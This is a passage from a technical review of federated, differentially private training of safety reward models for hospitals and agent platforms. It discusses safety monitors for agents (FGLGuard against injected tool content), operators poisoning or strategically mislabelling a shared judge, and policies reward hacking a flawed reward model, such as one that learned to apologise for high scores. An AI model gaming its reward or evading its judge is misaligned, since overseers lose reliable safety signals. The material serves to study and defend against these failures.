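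### Experiments on unequal losses

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, measured the combined effect on small networks that are now very old. They trained one to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500, compared with about 6,000 for each other digit:

| Training | Accuracy on "8" (500 images) | Accuracy on "2" (about 6,000 images) |
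|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | – |
| Noise only | 93% | – |
| Clipping and noise, ε=6.23 | 77% | 98% |

In a test set with the same mix of digits, fewer than 1% of the images would be 8s, so the 20-point drop in accuracy on 8s would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.2 points.

Clipping and noise did far more damage together than separately. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that with noise alone, the rare digit's gradients were large enough to outweigh the noise, and that with clipping alone, they could still change parts of the network that the other digits didn't affect. Neither effect helped when clipping and noise were combined. Longer training did not close the gap, and with only 50 images the private network could not learn the digit.

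The training method caused this loss, so better methods could reduce it. The definition of differential privacy does not explain the loss, because with 500 images at ε=6.23 the $e^{k\varepsilon}$ limit is far too loose to matter.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also found that private training reduced accuracy more for the smaller group when they used 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In photographs of plants and animals, the private model did much worse on the smaller classes, except that it recognised reptiles well although they were fairly rare. This fits the theory in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), which traces unequal losses to the size of a group's distinguishing features as well as to clipping and the amount of data. Private training may therefore reduce accuracy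 less for an obvious rare harm than for a subtle but more common one.

Their federated experiment is less informative about privacy. It trained a next-word prediction model on data from 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users per round. The private and ordinary models had similar overall accuracy, but the private one produced a smaller range of words and did worse for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words. By the paper's own formula, however, the noise multiplier was only about 0.01, far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so the result mostly shows the effect of clipping.

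Some of these losses may come from poor tuning. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) re-examines a 2023 claim that unequal losses arise mainly when developers reuse settings from non-private training. But in the digit experiment, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose the learning rate that worked best for the private model. Zhao, Rehn and colleagues also found gaps of 5 to 10 points between clipping methods after tuning each one. Better tuning probably helps, but poor tuning is unlikely to explain all of the losses.

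### The long-tail argument

General patterns are often not enough for a model to recognise rare harms, so it may also need to memorise individual cases. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why. He treats a dataset as a mixture of many subgroups, such as different species of bird seen from different angles, most of them rare. In a dataset of $n$ examples, many subgroups appear exactly once. Some of them will make up about $1/n$ of future cases, while others are so unusual that they may never appear again, and the model can't tell which kind it has seen from a single example. To avoid missing the subgroups that recur, it has to memorise the labels of all the single examples.

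The effect can be large. Feldman considers 50,000 examples drawn from 50,000 subgroups. The second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third is one-third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their subgroup. A model that fits none of them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest possible.

A small ε prevents this memorisation. If ten labels are equally likely given the rest of the data, a model trained with ε=1 can predict a single example's label correctly at most 27% of the time. With two labels, safe and unsafe, a similar calculation gives a limit of 73%, which is also the share of labels that randomised response leaves unchanged at ε=1.

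Limiting memorisation raises error more for smaller groups. In one of Feldman's examples, one group supplies 50,000 examples and an equally varied group supplies 10,000. A limit as strict as the one ε=1.8 imposes adds about 1.5 percentage points to the larger group's error and 3.5 to the smaller group's. A psychiatric clinic with a few records covering many kinds of crisis resembles the smaller group.

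Later work supports the theory, with reservations. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) tested it on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, counts the results as confirmation. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorised cases can help a model handle new combinations of them. For example, a model that has memorised one case about a rare drug and another about a confused patient might better judge a confused patient's question about that drug.

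However, according to the survey, the theory's assumptions may not fit typical datasets, and memorising does harm when many labels are wrong. This is a concern for safety labels because annotators often disagree about harm. In Feldman's model, the benefit of memorising a label falls as the gap narrows between its chance of being right and that of the next most likely label. If a nurse's label has a 79% chance of being right, the benefit is about 58% of what it would be with perfect labels.

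### Recent tests on language models

No published work appears to measure how many rare harms a federated safety reward model still catches after private training. Researchers could measure this by cutting one harm category in the Safe RLHF data to 50 records, training one model with privacy noise and one without, and comparing how many harmful answers in that category each model catches.

The closest recent studies do not measure whether privacy noise hides rare safety signals. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) found that private training made language models less prone to stereotypes when they scored ready-made sentences, but not consistently when they generated text or answered questions. Developers should therefore test both the private reward model's scores and the policy trained on it.

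*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) reports that accuracy under differential privacy fell below 5% for many subgroups. Fairness measures sometimes improved at the same time because accuracy fell for every group, which narrowed the gaps between them.

### What each remedy gives up

**Starting from public safety data** raises the chance that the model flags a harm before it trains on any private records. With Gaussian noise at ε=1, five clients can raise that chance from 1% to at most 16%, or from 40% to at most 86%. But the public data has to contain the harm. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov started their face and wildlife models from networks trained on general public images, and large gaps remained. Hospital staff can cover some of the missing harms by writing invented cases from general clinical knowledge, which uses none of the privacy budget. The hospitals give up some control over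 what counts as harm, because the model starts with the judgments of whoever labelled the public data.

**Using more clients per round** helps only up to a point. If all million phones took part in every round, with enough extra noise to keep ε at 1.1, the signal from ten phones would rise from 0.3 to 2.3 times the noise. That would take a thousand times as much computation on the phones, and there would be no more phones to add. Daly and colleagues found that larger rounds improve the signal-to-noise ratio for a fixed amount of total work, but they warn that the benefit to each training step diminishes. The five hospitals already take part in every round, so they would have to recruit more hospitals whose patients have experienced the same harm.

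**Trusted hardware** can let a model meet the same privacy guarantee with less noise, although that guarantee still limits how much the model can learn from any one report. In Google's older system, only 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones contributed to a Japanese keyboard model over 38 days, and the system was more likely to pick phones that were available more often. The new system, which uses trusted hardware, used all 17.8 million uploads it had collected in about six days, without favouring any of them.

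For an English model, the better schedule reduced the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16. A harm equally common in both systems would then need only about half as many reports to stand out. Daly and colleagues tested average typing speed and how often users changed suggestions, not accuracy on rare words, so this benefit is unconfirmed. The hospitals would also need hardware that can run a much larger language model than Google has trained this way. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) proposes using trusted hardware to verify private training on ordinary graphics cards with modest overhead. In either case, the hospitals have to trust the hardware maker.

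**Pooling related harms** increases the number of reports for each signal. If eight kinds of medication error have three reports each, a single category for all of them would have 24. Pooling helps only if the reports push the model in similar directions, which merging their labels doesn't guarantee. The model may also start to flag harmless questions about the same drugs. No experiment on safety labels seems to have tested this trade-off.

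Counting rare records several times, the usual treatment for scarce data, doesn't work here. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out, it breaks the limit on each record's influence that the privacy guarantee depends on. Giving routine records less weight stays within that limit and keeps them from outweighing the rare ones, but it doesn't make the rare signal larger compared with the noise.

**A separate channel for serious incidents** is the only one of these remedies that can work when just one patient has encountered the harm. The hospital would ask the patient or the family for permission to show the report to outside reviewers. The reviewers could add a rule to the filter the same day. They could also write fictional conversations that contain the same mistake but involve a different patient and circumstances, and the model could train on those without privacy noise.

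This gives up the formal guarantee for the records that are easiest to identify. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area with early-onset Parkinson's disease, whose question could reveal who wrote it even without a name. Rare records also leave clearer traces in a model. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) planted records in a set of coloured digit images and tested how easily an observer could detect them in the trained model. The resulting lower bound on ε was 1.145 for a record from a minority group and 0.043 for one from the majority.

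Consent is difficult too. A patient in crisis may be unable to give it, and the people who refuse may have experienced different harms from those who agree.

Hospitals could instead keep differential privacy for the incident files but use a larger ε. Feldman suggests giving subgroups different privacy levels if the gain in accuracy justifies the risk, and Xu and colleagues' system lets each client choose its own. But when clients add their own noise, a file of 20 incidents at ε=8 still needs about 25 times as much noise as a file of 4,000 records at ε=1. For a harm that only one or two patients have experienced, hospitals would do better to ask for consent and have people rewrite the case.

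## When the clients are AI agents, and some are faulty or hostile

Suppose the hospitals' assistant starts to take actions as well as answer questions. It opens a patient's record, checks for drug interactions, orders a repeat prescription and messages the patient. The safety reward model has to score the whole sequence of actions, known as a trajectory. *Federated Agent Optimization* describes each step by what the agent saw, what it did, the result and any feedback, which often arrives only at the last step.

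### Where the labels come from

Checking forty actions takes a nurse much longer than comparing two answers, so the hospitals need other sources of labels too. Staff already correct some actions, as when a pharmacist cancels an order. Tools report outcomes, such as a rejected order or a deleted file. Another AI model can read and label every trajectory.

All of these labels have gaps. Corrections cover only the actions that somebody reviewed. Tool outputs show whether an action succeeded, but an order for the wrong patient can go through without an error message. Model verdicts are easy to collect, but *Federated Agent Optimization* cites work on web agents in which no single model judged trajectories reliably across benchmarks. If every hospital uses the same model as a judge, all of their labels will contain that model's mistakes.

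Trajectories also contain text that outsiders wrote, such as web pages and incoming messages. This text can influence both the agent and a model that labels its actions, so even an honest hospital can send the shared model a harmful update. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Architecture for Multi-Tenant Agent Systems* (Kale, 2026) recommends keeping trusted labels separate from untrusted content and recording where each training example came from. Kale, who works at Cisco, submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and the July version expires in January 2027.

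Agents also complicate the choice of a unit of privacy. One patient may appear in fifty trajectories, and one trajectory may involve thirty patients if the agent opens a ward list. According to Kale, protecting users or whole organisations is often more relevant for agents than protecting single records. In the draft's worked example, 25 of 250 organisations take part in each of 100 rounds, and a noise multiplier of 2 gives ε of about 2.9 at δ=10⁻⁶. For an adapter with a million weights, the noise in each average would have length 80, while the update has length at most 1. A platform with 250 business customers is therefore still small for this kind of privacy, unless it trains far fewer weights.

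### Scoring a long sequence

Averaging harm scores over steps can hide a single very harmful action. If one action in a 50-step trajectory scores 1 and the others score 0, the average is only 0.02. Taking the highest score of any step avoids this but produces more false alarms. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of each other, would flag 39% of harmless 50-step trajectories. To keep that figure below 5%, it could flag only about 0.1% of harmless steps.

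Some harms also depend on a combination of steps. Opening a patient's record is normal and so is emailing an outside clinic, but emailing the record to the wrong clinic is a privacy breach. The judge therefore needs the earlier steps as input when it scores a later one. This is hard to train if each trajectory has only one label. If one step out of 50 is harmful, copying the label to every step would mark 49 harmless actions as harmful, while labelling each step separately takes much more work.

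Developers who train agents for usefulness often add several rewards together. *PFedMA* (2026), a system that learns which agent to call next, gives +1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and subtracts a point for badly formatted output. It also rewards individual steps. None of these rewards measures safety, so an agent could earn the full reward for a correct answer reached by opening records it had no reason to see. The hospitals would still need to score harm separately, as with single answers.

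### How an agent changes its own training data

An unchanged judge can detect a smaller share of harmful trajectories over time because the agent it judges changes. Suppose 100 trajectories a month contain an order for the wrong patient, which the judge detects, and another 100 contain a privacy breach, which it misses. The hospitals train the agent against the judge, and wrong orders fall to 5 while breaches stay at 100. The agent is safer, but the judge now detects only about 5% of the remaining harmful trajectories, down from 50%.

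The next round of training would also include only five wrong orders, so the judge might lose its ability to recognise them. Hospitals can prevent this by keeping old trajectories in the training data. They also need fresh labels for harms that the judge misses, and those labels have to come from another source.

Blocking actions creates another gap, because a blocked action has no outcome. If the judge always blocks a safe kind of action, no tool result will show the mistake. Staff would have to review a random sample of blocked actions to find it.

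### A proposed design for a shared judge

*Federated Agent Optimization*, from October 2026, found no existing federated judge of trajectories but proposes a design for one. A shared network $g_\phi$ turns a trajectory $\tau$ into a numerical summary, and client $k$'s own small network $h_{\psi_k}$ turns the summary into a score:

$$R_k(\tau)=h_{\psi_k}\big(g_\phi(\tau)\big).$$

Each client trains both networks to predict its own outcomes but sends only its changes to $g_\phi$. The clients could then learn from each other which features of a trajectory matter, while each keeps its own view of what counts as a good result.

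In this design, $h_{\psi_k}$ determines what counts as harmful and never leaves the client, but for safety it is the part the hospitals most need to share. They would still need a common model for judging harm that no client can adapt, such as a second small network trained on agreed labels for clear harms.

In the variant that uses fewer resources, clients only score reward functions that the server proposes. Each client returns the correlation between the proposed reward and its own actual outcomes, and the server picks the function with the highest total. This could work for common problems, but a hospital whose agent has never caused harm can't compute a correlation because its safety outcomes don't vary. For a rare harm, the choice might depend on one or two hospitals.

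### FGLGuard: a shared detector for teams of agents

The closest experiment so far is FGLGuard, which Yu, Jiang and colleagues described in September 2026 in *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning*. They built it to detect unsafe behaviour in teams of AI agents whose operators can't share their records. It is close to the federated evaluator that *Federated Agent Optimization* failed to find, but it is designed to block actions, and Yu and colleagues did not train agents against its scores.

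A small, fixed language model turns each message into 384 numbers. A network with about half a million weights combines each agent's messages with those of the agents that write to it and gives each agent a risk score between 0 and 1. The operators train this network by federated averaging with FedProx's proximal term. The server then sets the blocking threshold so that the guard blocks at most 10% of harmless episodes in the validation data. A blocked agent gets one chance to rewrite its answer.

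Yu and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe episode gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For their test across different kinds of data, they simulated eight clients, two for each of four datasets:

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Federated | Pooled |
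|---|---|---|---|
| Tool injection | Known by construction | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Agent-SafetyBench | A safety model | 0.673 | 0.662 |
| R-Judge | People | 0.797 | 0.798 |
| AgentDojo | Automatic checks | 0.589 | 0.619 |

Federated training lost at most 0.03 compared with pooling the data, but both methods score poorly on two of the benchmarks. The federated detector ranks about a third of pairs wrongly on Agent-SafetyBench and 41% on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test set has only 47 episodes, about 18 of them unsafe, so the standard error is roughly 0.09 and the result is hardly distinguishable from guessing. A small difference between two weak detectors doesn't show that federated training would match pooling on a task the model can learn.

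The labels may be partly responsible. GPT-5 relabelled samples of 100 Agent-SafetyBench episodes, and its agreement with the original safety model was 0.38 to 0.43 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

FGLGuard did better when all clients held the same kind of data, scoring 0.726 on Agent-SafetyBench, 0.895 on R-Judge and 0.680 on AgentDojo. Clients training alone averaged 0.666, 0.762 and 0.584. These results are the most encouraging for operators who run similar agents. Yu and colleagues also report that FGLGuard beat pooled training on all three datasets, but dividing data among clients shouldn't by itself improve a model. The proximal term may have reduced overfitting, and pooled training could use a similar penalty.

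The clients' data in that comparison were unrealistically similar. When Yu and colleagues divided the Agent-SafetyBench episodes so that half of the clients had no unsafe ones, AUROC fell to 0.578 with the proximal term and 0.522 with ordinary FedAvg, while pooled training stayed at about 0.7. Real operators may well be divided like this, with some having had incidents and others none.

Unsafe episodes are also much rarer in practice than in these datasets, where they make up 38% to 53% of episodes. In a test with a less extreme split and 5% unsafe episodes, the detector caught 22% of the unsafe episodes at a false-alarm rate of up to 10%. Out of 1,000 episodes, it would catch 11 of the 50 unsafe ones and wrongly flag up to 95 safe ones.

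In a live test on AgentDojo, FGLGuard reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 40.1% to 23.0%, and the agents completed slightly more of their ordinary tasks. This was a single run of the version trained only on AgentDojo data. The detector's performance also depends on how the agents are connected. When trained on teams that pass messages along a chain, it scored 0.874 on similar teams but 0.559 on teams with random connections, so an operator that reorganises its agents may have to retrain the detector.

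#### What the server can see

FGLGuard protects privacy only by keeping the raw episodes with the operators. The published procedure includes neither differential privacy nor secure aggregation. The server receives each client's weights and dataset size, plus a risk score and a safe/unsafe label for every validation episode. Those labels reveal how individual episodes ended. FGLGuard fails the privacy test set at the start because it states no $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ or unit of protection.

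Some of this would be easy to fix. The server needs only the number of safe and unsafe episodes above each of, say, 100 possible thresholds to choose one. Clients could send these counts under secure aggregation instead of individual scores. Yu and colleagues did avoid the mistake of sharing numerical versions of messages instead of the text. They point out that others can turn these numbers back into almost the original wording.

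### Why a thousand agents may count as three

Having a thousand agents as clients, rather than a few hospitals, helps average out the privacy noise, because the noise is independent for each client. The agents' mistakes may remain after averaging, because many agents run on the same model or on models with similar training.

Suppose $n$ agents judge the same action, their errors have equal variance, and every pair of errors has correlation $\rho$. The average of their judgments is then as precise as the average of

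$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. At $\rho=0.3$, ten agents are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.26 and a thousand 3.33. The limit is $1/\rho$, however many agents take part. Adding another thousand agents would raise the total by 0.004, while one equally accurate person whose mistakes are unrelated to the agents' would raise it by 1.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models acting as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the panel worth about 2.2 independent judges. The panel reached 72.0% accuracy, and the best single model reached 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote. All nine models were wrong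 on 51 of the 1,000 questions.

Other tasks give similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges that compared pairs of responses, making them worth 3.5 independent judges. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among three forecasting models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. More accurate models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more similar.

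None of these studies tested judgments of agents' actions. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula gives an exact ratio of variances only if the error variances are equal, so it is only a rough guide when some judges are much less accurate than others. The formula also applies to repeated judgments of the same thing, whereas a thousand agents encounter many different situations. From the real outcomes of those situations, the model can learn about harms that a single agent would never meet. Operators should therefore put more effort into collecting real outcomes and human corrections than into adding model verdicts.

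### What robust aggregation can bound

With many clients, some will send bad updates. A hospital's software might swap the labels "safe" and "unsafe", or an operator might deliberately try to weaken the reward model. Robust aggregation rules limit the damage even if the server can't identify the clients at fault.

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the clients' values separately for each weight. If fewer than half of the clients are bad, the result always lies within the range of the good clients' values. A trimmed mean drops the $k$ highest and $k$ lowest values for each weight and averages the rest, which gives the same guarantee if at most $k$ clients are bad. If updates are clipped to length $C$, $b$ bad clients out of $n$ can shift the average by at most $2bC/n$ per round from what it would have been if they had sent honest updates.

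Here are the results for a single weight and seven clients, with $k=1$ and $C=1.5$:

| The clients' updates | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six between 0.8 and 1.2 that average 1, and a faulty one of −50 | −6.3 | 1.0 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Six of 0, and one of 1 from a client that has seen a new harm | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Four of 0, and three of 1 from clients that have seen it | 0.43 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

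The median and the trimmed mean almost remove the faulty update in the first row, but in the second they also remove the only truthful report of a new harm, because they do not separate rare experiences from faults. Among the five hospitals, they would often discard the psychiatric clinic's update. These rules are reliable only when most clients are honest and have similar data, so that an unusual update is probably a bad one.

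Correlated errors can make median aggregation work against the honest clients. If 60% of operators label their data with the same model, and that model misses a kind of harm, those operators form the majority. The median then reflects their error and excludes the updates of operators whose staff noticed the harm.

The guarantees also weaken as the model grows. If the honest clients' values for each weight differ by 0.001, bad clients can shift each median by up to 0.001. Over a million weights, these shifts can add up to a total length of 1, which is the clipping limit for an entire update in the privacy examples. Luo and colleagues consider it an open question whether the median and the trimmed mean keep their guarantees for large language models. Clipping limits each round separately, so a client that pushes in the same direction every time can still have a large effect.

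For five hospitals that know each other, clipping is the best default because it keeps the minority's signal. The server can also compare updates and ask the hospitals about unusual ones instead of discarding them automatically. A large platform with unknown operators has a greater need for a median or trimmed mean, along with a separate way to report rare incidents. It also has to verify who its clients are, as Kale requires, because an operator that registers a hundred times could become the majority.

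### Privacy hides the updates that need checking

Computing the median or the trimmed mean requires every client's values, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. Kale calls this a trade-off that each federation has to make explicitly. It can put privacy first and check only the combined update and the finished model. It can let a trusted party inspect individual updates, which weakens privacy. Or it can use cryptographic proofs or protected hardware to check certain properties of an update without revealing it.

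A proof that an update's length is at most $C$ makes clipping enforceable even on an unwilling client, but it doesn't show that the client trained on real data or used honest labels. Inspecting individual updates would also be of limited use if clients add their own privacy noise. With ten clients and a million weights, each client's share of the noise from the earlier example has a length of about 316, while the update itself has a length of at most 1.

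Grouping the clients is a possible compromise. The server could divide 100 clients into 20 groups of five, use secure aggregation within each group and take the median of the 20 averages. Nine bad clients can spoil at most nine groups, so the median stays within the range of the good groups. A median over the 100 individual clients would tolerate 49 bad ones. Grouping also means the server sees sums over five clients instead of 100, so each group must add the full privacy noise, which makes the noise in the overall total about 4.5 times as large.

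Differential privacy provides some protection because it limits how much any one client, truthful or hostile, can change the model, provided that the clipping can be enforced. At the noise levels that five hospitals would need, however, the model would learn little even from truthful clients.

### Clients that report strategically

A client can weaken the shared judge without breaking any rule. An operator whose agents often come close to a limit benefits from a lenient judge, and can get one by labelling borderline actions as safe and then training exactly as the protocol requires. Its updates would look like those of a client that honestly disagrees about which actions are safe. A hospital may also leave incidents out of its data because they are embarrassing.

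*Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyses clients that gain money, status or access from a measured score. These clients have a reason to improve the score instead of the model, and privacy protection makes this harder to detect. The paper measures the damage by how much true performance falls when a given share of clients behave this way. Its evidence comes from simulations and a standard set of clothing images, which support the general argument but are a weak guide to how often operators would misreport harm.

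FGLGuard's averaging rule could give clients an incentive to exaggerate how much data they hold. The rule protects small domains by giving every domain, or type of data, the same total weight. It then divides that weight among the domain's clients by the amount of data they report. If a domain has two clients with equal amounts of data and one claims ten times as much as it has, that client's share of the weight rises from 50% to 91%. A fixed cap on each client's weight would reduce the benefit of exaggerating.

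Kim, Choi and colleagues recommend combining public tests with private ones that clients can't prepare for, and auditing the clients with the most opportunity to manipulate their scores. Penalties have to be large enough to deter misreporting. If misreporting is worth 1 unit per round to an operator and an audit that would catch it happens in 5% of rounds, the penalty must exceed 20 units. They also warn that harsh penalties can drive honest clients away, and that one departure can lead to others. To audit a hospital, an outside reviewer would compare a sample of its labels with the original records on site, which is slow but keeps the records in the hospital.

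Some clients may contribute as little as possible. *Federated Agent Optimization* points out that a selfish client gains from the others' updates, while its own updates mainly help the others. A hospital that sends nothing still gets the shared judge, unless the federation limits access to contributors.

Each client can also protect itself by testing a shared component before adopting it. *Federated Agent Optimization* proposes that a client accept a component only if it improves results on the client's own held-out tasks by more than twice a statistical error bound. For a single component, 200 test tasks and 95% confidence, the component must improve results by 21 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point improvement this way would take about 3,500 tasks. The bound is conservative, and comparing the old and new versions on the same tasks could require fewer. But the test was designed to measure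 general performance, and a hospital checking for harm would have far fewer relevant cases.

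## Testing the model and deciding whether to use it

A hospital with twenty incidents can't test a shared reward model properly on its own, but five hospitals can test it together. Even an accurate model may not be worth using, because it takes staff time and reduces patients' privacy, and a less demanding way of judging harm might work as well.

### Comparing it with four rivals

The hospitals should score the federated model and these four rivals on the same held-out cases:

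- A model that each hospital trains alone. The largest hospital, with 4,000 pairs, may gain little from the others' data, while the psychiatric clinic with 200 may gain a lot, so each needs its own comparison.
- A model trained on pooled records from patients who consent. The hospitals should also run federated training on just those records, because otherwise the two models would differ in their data as well as in the training method.
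- A model trained only on public safety data, which uses no patient records and needs no privacy noise.
- A language model that judges answers against a central set of written rules, which clinicians can change within a day.

When two models score about the same, the cases where they disagree help show which is better. Suppose that out of 300 harmful answers, the federated model catches 12 that the public model misses and misses 4 that the public model catches. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 8% of the time.

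Existing experiments leave out most of these comparisons. Wu and colleagues compared FedBis with the original policy and with two other kinds of federated training. They didn't test a public preference model, which might have given the server the same gains without clients. Kim and colleagues included local and pooled training but no public reward model.

Public reward models do well on standard safety tests. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 450 safety prompts with four responses each. The 21 leading models it lists picked the right response 88% to 97% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. However, the right response was always the one that didn't comply with the request, so a model that preferred refusals could score well but would be useless to a toxicology ward.

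Public models also disagree with each other. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that some reward models ranked full compliance with harmful requests first whatever the user's motive, while others ranked it lower. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered the inputs of two safety benchmarks and found weaknesses in nearly every model, so the hospitals should add reworded copies of their test cases.

The strongest alternative to federated training may combine public data with written rules. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a model that takes a guideline as input along with each response. It ranked responses by severity more accurately than the models it was compared with, but it was the only one trained for ranking, and most of the test pairs came from the same procedure as its training data. Clinicians could write their own guideline for such a model without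 any further training.

### Adding written rules to federated training

In *Toward Responsible Federated Large Language Models*, Noh and Baek (2025) ran the closest experiment on written rules in a federation, though they trained a policy rather than a reward model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and simulated 20 clients, each with 1,000 responses to sensitive questions. About 30% of the responses were harmful. Five clients took part in each of 50 rounds.

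Noh and Baek then added two protections. The first was a safety filter. The server tuned the classifier Llama Guard 3 and sent it to the clients so they could discard harmful responses before training. The second was constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own harmful answers according to written principles, then learns to prefer the rewritten versions. The server used the principle of avoiding harmful responses and ran 50 training steps after each round. This took 3.2 minutes, compared with 80 minutes for a full pass.

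| Training | AdvBench | HHH | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 99.6% | 60.0% | 6.8 |
| FedAvg | 72.5% | 49.3% | 2.7 |
| FedAvg with the filter | 81.2% | 51.8% | 2.4 |
| FedAvg with constitutional AI | 96.2% | 57.3% | 5.8 |
| FedAvg with both | 96.3% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

Noh and Baek report an improvement of over 20% on AdvBench, which refers to a rise of 23.8 percentage points. The policy answered 96.3% of 520 harmful requests harmlessly, up from 72.5%. Their test counted an answer as harmless if it contained certain phrases, so it probably measured refusals more than actual harm.

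The gain also only repairs damage from the harmful training data. The original policy scored 99.6%, so on this test it would have been better not to train at all. The version with both protections beat the original on HHH, a multiple-choice test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but only by about 16 of 438 questions. Noh and Baek did not apply constitutional AI to the original policy without federated training, so the experiment can't show whether the clients' data added anything.

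The filter's performance is a reason for caution about relying on public safety models. Before tuning, Llama Guard 3 caught only 0.5% of the harmful responses in the clients' data, perhaps because the dataset also counts one-sided opinions on contested questions as harmful. After tuning on 20,000 labelled examples, it caught 73.7%, but 43% of the responses it flagged were acceptable. These figures imply that filtering cut the harmful share of the training data from 30% to about 13% and discarded about a quarter of the acceptable responses. This step is unsuitable for hospitals training a safety reward model, because the model needs correctly labelled harmful examples to learn from.

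### Results by group and by kind of harm

Averages can hide failures on small groups and rare harms, so the hospitals need a separate result for each. If a harm makes up 1% of test pairs and accuracy on it falls from 95% to 50%, the average falls by only 0.45 percentage points.

Each result should include the share of harmful answers that the model catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful answer.

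When groups are small, chance differences between their results can look like unfairness. Kim and colleagues had only 50 test pairs for each of their 34 real annotators, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7 points across annotators, the same as FedGD's. Even if the model served everyone equally well, the lowest of the 34 results would typically be about 14 points below the average. FedAvg's standard deviation of 9 points suggests some real differences in how well it serves different annotators.

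Testing many combinations causes a similar problem. Five hospitals and the 14 harm categories of the Safe RLHF data would give 70 results. If each had a 5% chance of falsely indicating a failure, three or four would do so on average. The hospitals should retest apparent failures on new cases before changing the model.

### How many test cases are enough?

If a model misses a share $p$ of harmful answers, the chance that it misses none of $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the miss rate after a perfect result:

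$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

No misses in 300 cases therefore means that the true miss rate is probably below 1%. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, finding 300 cases takes about three million conversations:

| Harmful cases | Upper bound after no misses | Upper bound after one miss | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% | 300,000 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 1 million |
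| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 30 million |

Reading three million conversations at one a minute would take a reviewer 50,000 hours. Searching complaints, incident reports and cancelled orders is much faster. The hospitals can't use the reward model itself for the search, because it would find only cases it had already caught. Keyword searches have a milder version of this problem, because they find mostly obvious cases. Reading a random sample of the remaining conversations can reveal some of what the search missed.

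Clinicians could also write 300 fictional cases. But fifty variations on one scenario provide little more evidence than a single case, and the resulting bound applies only to cases like the ones they wrote. If real cases are used for testing, the model can't also train on them. If the psychiatric clinic set aside 60 of its 200 pairs, the model would lose 30% of the clinic's training data, and even if it made no misses on the test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

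### Training a policy against the model

A reward model can do well on all these tests and still produce a harmful policy. Suppose it gives its highest scores to a dangerous type of answer that makes up 1% of what the policy writes, and scores everything else correctly. Only one test answer in a hundred would expose the flaw. But a system that generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score would return a dangerous answer 15% of the time. With 100 answers, it would do so 63% of the time.

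Reinforcement learning can exploit the same flaw by making high-scoring answers more common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a reward model that is accurate on the original answers may be inaccurate on the answers that training moves the policy towards. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this can keep a policy from reaching the best result even with unlimited training data. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to favour apologies. The policy kept apologising to earn high scores, and training collapsed.

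#### How well benchmarks predict the result

Malik and colleagues found that a reward model's benchmark score is a good predictor of how well it selects answers. They had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between a model's average score on RewardBench 2 and its results on these tasks was 0.87.

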